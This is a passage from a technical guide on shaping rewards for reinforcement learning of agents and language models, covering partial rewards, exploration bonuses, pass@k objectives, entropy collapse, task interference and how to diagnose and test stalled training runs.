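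The opposite order worked for the programming tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*, described earlier. The starting success rate probably explains the difference. A sparse phase lets an agent explore freely if it sometimes reaches the goal by chance, but a model learns nothing from it if every sample fails.

When a partial reward comes first, the time of the switch matters a great deal. In the coding example with a partial reward of 0.8, suppose the designer lowers that reward to -1 partway through. Following the average updates, the further time until the policy writes the fully correct program half the time is:

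| Partial reward removed at time | Probability of the fully correct program then | Further time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 52 |
| 10 | 0.16% | about 190 |
| 20 | 0.06% | over 400 |
| 100 | 0.009% | about 2,800 |

In this example, the partial reward is purely harmful because the two programs share no features. If the policy learns something from partial success that it needs for full success, the full success rate should rise during the warm-up. If the rate falls instead, that is a reason to switch immediately.

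Gradually annealing a partial reward has little effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the reward's size in groups without a full success. A designer who wants a gradual change has to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Exploration bonuses and their weight

An exploration bonus pays for novelty instead of progress, so the designer doesn't need to know where the goal is. The simplest version counts visits. The bonus in EXPLORS is

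λ / √((λ/B)² + number of visits),

where B is the bonus for a state with no previous visits and λ controls how slowly it declines. With λ equal to B, the bonus falls to a tenth after 99 visits. In large environments, the count covers groups of similar states.

Unlike a potential, a bonus changes the total return, so it can make unsuccessful exploration worthwhile, but it can also change the best policy. Researchers have tried to encourage exploration without changing the best policy by subtracting the bonus before the episode ends. According to Bahrpeyma, early corrections of this type did no better than training without a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. A later method, which intervenes only when the bonus would change which action is best, kept the benefit of the bonus.

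The break-even rule, with the same symbols as before (success probability p, reward R and k penalties of size c), gives limits for the weight. Attempting the task is worthwhile if

bonus from attempting − bonus from not attempting > kc − pR.

An agent that almost never succeeds and incurs seven penalties of 0.008 needs about 0.06 more bonus from attempting than from staying put. A bonus can offset a small penalty in this way, as on the invisible path. The same inequality sets an upper limit on the bonus weight when success ends the episode. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time for a reward of 1, but could collect a bonus of 0.02 per step for another 60 steps by not finishing, then finishing gives up 1.2 in bonus for an expected reward of 0.9. Halving the weight reduces the lost bonus to 0.6, which makes finishing the better choice.

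A sensible procedure is to record the bonus per episode under the starting policy, use the inequality to find a plausible range of weights, and test several weights across a factor of ten, comparing them on the task reward alone. Malegaonkar and colleagues chose a weight of 0.03 in this way and kept it for every network and environment.

Their results also show that a bonus is useful when the agent has to search for something. In the corridor task, where the agent has to look at an object and remember it, the E3B bonus raised the success rates of the three designs that had done no better than guessing by 42 to 48 percentage points. In a third task, the agent saw a sequence of symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat it backwards, so there was nothing to search for. No bonus changed success in that task by more than 8 points.

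A bonus based on surprise can also lead an agent to watch random noise indefinitely, because the noise is always surprising. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny bonus becomes the whole training signal in a group where every attempt fails.

### Training for at least one success in k attempts

Another way to favour rare successes is to change the objective instead of adding a reward. Ordinary training maximises p, the chance that one answer is correct. Pass@k training maximises the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient is

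k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p.

The middle factor is the probability that the other k − 1 answers all fail. A success gets credit only in that case, so successes get more weight when they are rarer. The table compares pass@8 with standard GRPO, whose weight in large groups is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Training on the average success rate gives a weight of 1 for every p.

| Success rate on the prompt | Pass@8 weight | GRPO weight |
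|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 | 3.3 |

Pass@8 gives extra weight to prompts with success rates below about 26% and, unlike standard GRPO, almost no weight to prompts the model mostly solves. The pass@k weight never exceeds k, so it can't make up for a success rate of one in a million, and a group with no successes still gives no signal.

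Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive unbiased estimates of this gradient for any k up to the number of samples. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, treat every possible set of k answers from a group as one attempt, normalise the sets' rewards, and give each answer the average advantage of the sets it belongs to. For a group of 8 and k = 4, the advantages are:

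| Successes in the group | GRPO: success, failure | Pass@4: success, failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, -0.38 | 1.00, -0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73, -0.58 | 0.52, -0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00, -1.00 | 0.12, -0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77, -1.29 | 0, 0 |

With five successes, every set of four samples contains at least one success, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient. Pass@4 advantages are smaller throughout, so the learning rate may need to be higher.

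In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments with Gemma 2 models, larger values of k let the model solve more and harder problems, and training made progress on a difficult problem set where ordinary training had stalled. Reducing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Chen and colleagues similarly found that pass@k training followed by ordinary training raised single-attempt accuracy. The ordinary training matters because pass@k gives almost no extra reward for raising a 50% success rate to 90%.

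Walder and Karkhanis also cover rewards with several levels, where the objective becomes the best reward among k answers. This can weaken the effect of a partial reward. In the coding example at time 10, the policy writes the partly correct program 88% of the time and the fully correct one 0.16% of the time. Ordinary training then lowers the log-probability of the fully correct program by about 0.16 per unit of time. Training with k = 8 raises it by about 0.0045 per unit of time, because another partly correct program adds almost nothing to a set that already contains one. At the start of training, though, the fully correct program still loses probability with k = 8. Training with k = 8 also hardly discourages the remaining wrong programs, so the designer would still have to return to k = 1 later.

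### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair | Evidence | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too sparse, control task | Exploration bonus, or potential-based shaping with a value function | Good for bonuses in tasks that require searching; for potentials, proof of safety but mostly value-based experiments | The agent pursues novelty; a badly handled final state changes the best policy |
| Too sparse, language model | Pass@k if some samples succeed; otherwise easier tasks or a better starting policy | Exact mathematics and encouraging experiments for pass@k | Little pressure to become reliable |
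| Penalty too large | Reduce or delay the penalty; add a bonus if it has to stay | Clear arithmetic; a large effect of bonuses in one environment | More of the penalised behaviour early on |
| Partial reward too attractive | Lower it or remove it early; best-of-k objective | Theory and small experiments for lowering it; mainly calculation for best-of-k | No signal if full success is too rare |
| Mixed scales | Put tasks on the same range, or normalise them separately | Moderate, from experiments with several rewards | Small or noisy rewards gain too much influence |

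Potential-based shaping is missing from the last three rows because it doesn't change the differences between policies' returns. If a penalty makes trying worse than waiting, it still does after shaping, and the difference in return between a partial and a full success stays the same.

If a run has several faults, the mixed reward scales should be fixed first, because changing the scale later would undo any tuning of the bonus weight or potential. A bonus weight or potential that suits rewards between 0 and 1 will be far too small for a task with a reward of 100.

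## Diagnosing a run that has stopped improving

Each of these repairs is meant for a different fault, but the faults can produce very similar curves of average reward. The curve goes flat whether the agent never finds the full reward, has stopped attempting the task, or keeps completing only part of it. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs to log a few more metrics and sometimes do a short extra run.

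### What to log

The log should include these numbers at regular intervals:

- the share of samples at each reward level
- the rate of full success, both in training and on a fixed set of test prompts
- the policy's entropy, separately for successful and failed samples
- the share of groups with any variation in reward, and the share that contain a full success
- the advantage that each component of the reward contributes
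- the share of answers that hit the length limit or contain no readable result

The code should compute all of these before it filters any samples. Many training systems discard groups in which every answer scores the same, and the average reward of the remaining groups can be far from the true average.

Liu and colleagues track the share of groups whose rewards vary during SCOPE-RL training and call it the effective gradient ratio. Adding almost any small continuous reward can push this ratio close to 100%, whether or not the reward helps, so it is worth also tracking the share of groups with a full success.

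When the total reward is a sum of components, GRPO's advantage splits exactly into one part for each:

contribution of component j to answer i = (answer i's reward from j − group mean of j) / standard deviation of the total reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and a formatting bonus earns 0.1. In a group of four answers, one succeeds and a different one gets the bonus. The average absolute contribution to the normalized advantage is 0.89 for success and 0.09 for the bonus. If no answer succeeds but one still gets the bonus, the contributions are 0 and 0.87. Averaging over both kinds of group would hide how much the bonus contributes when every answer fails, so it's best to log all-fail groups separately.

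The next table describes an invented run. A program earns 1 for passing every test, 0.4 for running without passing them all, and 0 for crashing. Each group has 8 samples, and all prompts are equally difficult.

| Step | Full success | Partial success | Failure | Average reward | Groups with variation | Groups with a full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 76% | 0.12 | 89% | 28% |
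| 100 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.23 | 99% | 34% |
| 200 | 3% | 75% | 22% | 0.33 | 90% | 22% |
| 400 | 1% | 95% | 4% | 0.39 | 34% | 8% |

The average reward more than triples while full success falls to a quarter of its starting rate. At step 200, the average is still rising and 90% of groups still provide a signal, so the problem shows only in the full-success columns.

Even with only two reward levels, the average can improve while a model becomes less likely to solve some problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics and tested them on four benchmarks. Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was lower than before training, and it kept falling.

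They also kept a fixed set of correct solutions written by the untrained model and found that the model became less likely to produce them during training. This check needs no new samples, so it works even when full success is too rare to measure. A fall doesn't prove that the model has lost ability, though, because it may now solve the same problems in different words.

### From symptom to test

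| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| No sample earns the full reward | The policy can't reach it, or the grader rejects good answers | Read some failures, then sample a few thousand more answers |
| Attempts become rare, and average reward settles near the score for doing nothing | A penalty above break-even | Compare the average reward of attempts with that of doing nothing, using saved samples |
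| Average reward levels off near the partial reward while full success is flat or falling | A partial reward that is too attractive | Recompute the advantages of an early batch with a lower partial reward, then make a short run from that point |
| Entropy drops sharply early on, and some seeds succeed while others stall | Updates that are too large | Repeat several seeds at a third of the learning rate |
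| A minor reward rises while success falls, and it supplies most of the advantage in all-fail groups | A small reward term taking over | Recompute the advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, then make a short run that way |
| Some tasks improve while others stall or get worse | Interference between tasks | Train on one of the stalled tasks alone |

The problems in the third and fourth rows can look alike, because an agent that commits too early often settles on a behavior that only partly succeeds. Comparing runs with different seeds helps tell them apart. The reward spacing is the more likely cause if every run stalls at the same reward level, and the update size is more likely if some runs do well and others do badly.

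Some runs stop improving for reasons unrelated to the reward levels. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a run with a pass-or-fail reward in which accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every group then failed, so the reward provided little signal for recovery. Tracking answer length and format makes this problem visible, whereas a designer who looked only at the reward might blame its levels.

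### Learning one thing at a time

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a plateau that can arise under the simplest reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two conditions combine to cause it. Different parts of the task share parameters, so learning one part can undo what the agent learned about another. The agent also learns from its own samples, so it learns slowly about whatever it does badly.

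Their smallest example is a bandit with two contexts and two actions. The agent sees which context it is in and earns 1 for choosing the matching action. Each context has its own parameter, but a shared parameter also favours one action over the other in both contexts. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates in the two contexts, and let a₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and a₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). With exact average updates,

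rate of change of J₁ = 2a₁² − a₁a₂,

and the formula for J₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. The first term comes from the context's own rewards. The second comes from successes in the other context, which push the shared parameter the wrong way. The cosine similarity between the two contexts' gradients, which would be 0 if they didn't affect each other and -1 if they were exactly opposed, is always -0.5.

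Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time in the first context and 30% in the second. The formulas give rates of change of -0.003 and 0.069, so the agent gets worse in the first context even though the rewards there favour the right action. When both success rates are close to zero, the agent gets worse in the weaker context whenever its success rate there is less than half its success rate in the other. Schaul and colleagues calculate that about 59% of starting points near zero meet this condition, if all directions away from zero are equally likely.

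The agent returns to the first context only once it has nearly learned the second, and by then it may hardly ever succeed in the first. At the slowest point, the two success rates add up to 1, and their sum grows at a rate of about 2a₁², where a₁ is the success rate in the weaker context. This rate is 0.016 if a₁ is 10%, but only 0.0002 if a₁ has dropped to 1%. With a plateau rate of 0.0001, learning takes about ten times as long as learning both contexts together. In simulations that began with success rates adding up to 0.2, a fifth of the runs hit a plateau where the rate was 0.00001 or less.

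With eight contexts, the agent typically learned about three together and the rest one by one, and each plateau was much longer than the last. The effect disappeared when each context had its own network or when the agent learned from uniformly random actions instead of its own choices.

Neither context has a partial reward or a penalty, so no reward level is causing the problem here, but the relative size of the two rewards still matters. If success in the first context earned 2 instead of 1, the same calculation would give rates of change of 0.014 and 0.050, so both success rates would rise. Standard GRPO would cancel this difference in reward size.

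*POPE* tests how an easy problem affects learning on a hard one by training a language model on both. When the two were unrelated, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. When they were closely related, the easy problem helped slightly according to the paper's text but hindered learning according to a figure caption. In a larger experiment, adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer of them than it did without the easy ones.

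Nguyen and colleagues find a similar pattern across whole training sets, where the model got better at problems it had often solved before training but worse at the rest. They reduced this decline by training only on problems with low success rates and penalizing drift from the original model's behaviour.

### Entropy collapse

An agent can also stall because its policy becomes nearly deterministic before it has found the best behaviour. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, using a small two-dimensional world. The reward was 1 for reaching a nearby goal, 10 for reaching a distant one, and −0.01 for every step. They trained REINFORCE agents at 800 randomly chosen learning rates, for up to 100,000 episodes each.

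Below the best learning rate, agents learned slowly but were very likely to find a good policy. Above it, training time rose quickly and more runs failed. Higher rates made entropy fall faster, and the failed runs were stuck on a low-entropy plateau. Successful runs also had sudden drops in return, but they recovered while the policy was still varied enough to explore. This suggests that lost exploration does more damage than an occasional bad step. Runs failed even though the distant goal's reward was ten times the near one's, so wide reward spacing doesn't protect an agent that commits too early.

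RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales gradients much as Adam does, didn't remove the problem. The problem also occurred with PPO, and a simulated walking robot showed a similar trend. But some agents with neural networks failed even at low learning rates, which Jordan and colleagues couldn't explain. For PPO with neural networks, final entropy fell and then rose as the learning rate increased, before dropping suddenly at the rate where runs began to fail, so a single entropy reading at the end of a run can mislead.

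In language models, entropy usually falls even when training goes well. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Across training, performance R closely followed

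R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each case. If this relation holds, performance can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

Their explanation uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance of (log-probability, change in logit).

Entropy falls when likely outputs also have high advantages, because the change in a logit depends on the advantage. Take outputs A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If only A gets a reward of 1, the average update lowers entropy at a rate of 0.062 per unit of training time. If only C gets that reward, entropy rises at a rate of 0.032 and starts to fall only once C has become common.

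Cui and colleagues' remedy is to restrict updates for the tokens with the highest covariance. According to their summary in the documentation of the verl training library (*Recipe*, 2025), one version raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Later tests support the covariance formula but not the idea that entropy tracks performance. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes, with one run each. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. But one method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training and still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with the larger model, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

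In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one model without negative advantages and another without positive ones. The first had an entropy of 0.015 and the second 0.88, but their average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks were 42.3% and 42.7%. A third model, whose entropy they held near its starting level, reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.0% from a GRPO run whose entropy had collapsed.

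Part of the usual fall in entropy may reflect a higher success rate. Yu and colleagues found that failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones for every model they tested. If failures average 0.4 and successes average 0.2, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 70% lowers overall entropy from 0.36 to 0.26 without any change in either average.

A run can also go wrong while its entropy rises. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) shows that when an agent's attempts are similar and the failures dominate the update, training can make every sampled attempt less likely, including the successful ones. The agents that gave up on the invisible path also kept a high entropy. Low entropy is worrying mainly when the rate of full success has stalled well below what the model can achieve.

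Adding an entropy bonus is a quick but poor diagnostic test. In *POPE*, a bonus made entropy explode without making more of the hard problems solvable.

### Controlled tests

The logs can help identify a possible cause, but confirming it requires comparing runs that differ in only one way. The runs should start from a checkpoint saved before the plateau. In the coding example, removing the partial reward took far longer to help once the policy had settled on the partly correct program, so someone who ran a short test from the plateau would wrongly conclude that the partial reward didn't matter.

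Lowering a partial reward while keeping the rewards for failure and full success fixed tests the spacing without changing the range. If the rate of full success rises only in the runs with the lower reward, the spacing was at fault. If the rate falls further, the partial reward was probably helping the model learn something it needs. If nothing changes, the cause is probably elsewhere, provided that the new reward changed the advantages. With standard GRPO, it often doesn't. Recomputing the advantages of a saved batch with the new reward takes seconds and shows whether the test is worth running.

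The same approach works for a suspected penalty. If removing it brings back attempts and then successes, the penalty was too large for the current policy. If attempts return but successes don't, the agent is also failing to find the full reward.

One test is to divide the rewards, any fixed baseline and the entropy or KL weight by 10. With the plain update, this should leave training unchanged if the learning rate is also multiplied by 10. With Adam, the learning rate should stay the same. If the rescaled runs behave differently, some part of the code, such as reward clipping, a cap on the gradient or the value function, depends on the raw size of the rewards.

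If they behave the same, the next step is to lower the learning rate alone and train for proportionally longer. If fewer runs stall, that would mean the original updates were too large. If just as many stall at the same reward level, the reward spacing or a lack of successes is the likelier cause.

**One option is to restart from a policy that sometimes succeeds.** Brief supervised training can produce one, or the prompt can include the beginning of a correct solution, as in *POPE*. *POPE* uses the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once, and trains on equal numbers of prompts with and without it. The model then solved more of the hard problems without the opening, under the same pass-or-fail reward. This indicates that the reward was adequate and that the model lacked successes to learn from.

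If the rate of full success falls after such a restart, the reward or the updates are driving the policy away from full success, and finding more successes won't be enough. However, the restart policy shouldn't already succeed too often. In the coding example, if the fully correct program starts out at least as likely as every other program, its logit rises fastest even with a partial reward of 0.8, so a restart from that point would succeed despite the fault. Restarting from a policy with a success rate only slightly above the original one is a stricter test.

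If a stalled task improves when the model trains on it alone, from the same checkpoint and with the same number of samples, interference from other tasks is the likely cause. If it still stalls, the task is too hard for the policy or its own reward is faulty. Schaul and colleagues also suggest changing the network's size or structure and training on a fixed set of data. A plateau that disappears under these changes was probably due to interference.

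Each of these tests needs several seeds, because a single run can give the wrong answer. In the bandit simulations, some runs succeeded and others failed at the same learning rate. If 15% of runs stall, three runs will all succeed 61% of the time, and it takes 19 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one stall.

Comparing rewards also takes more runs than designers often use. Suppose four of five runs stall under the old reward and one of five under the new one. If the change had no effect, a split at least that favourable to the new reward would still occur about 10% of the time. If all five runs stalled under the old reward and none under the new one, the probability would be 0.4%. Schaul and colleagues recommend looking at individual learning curves, because averaging many runs smooths out plateaus that occur at different times.
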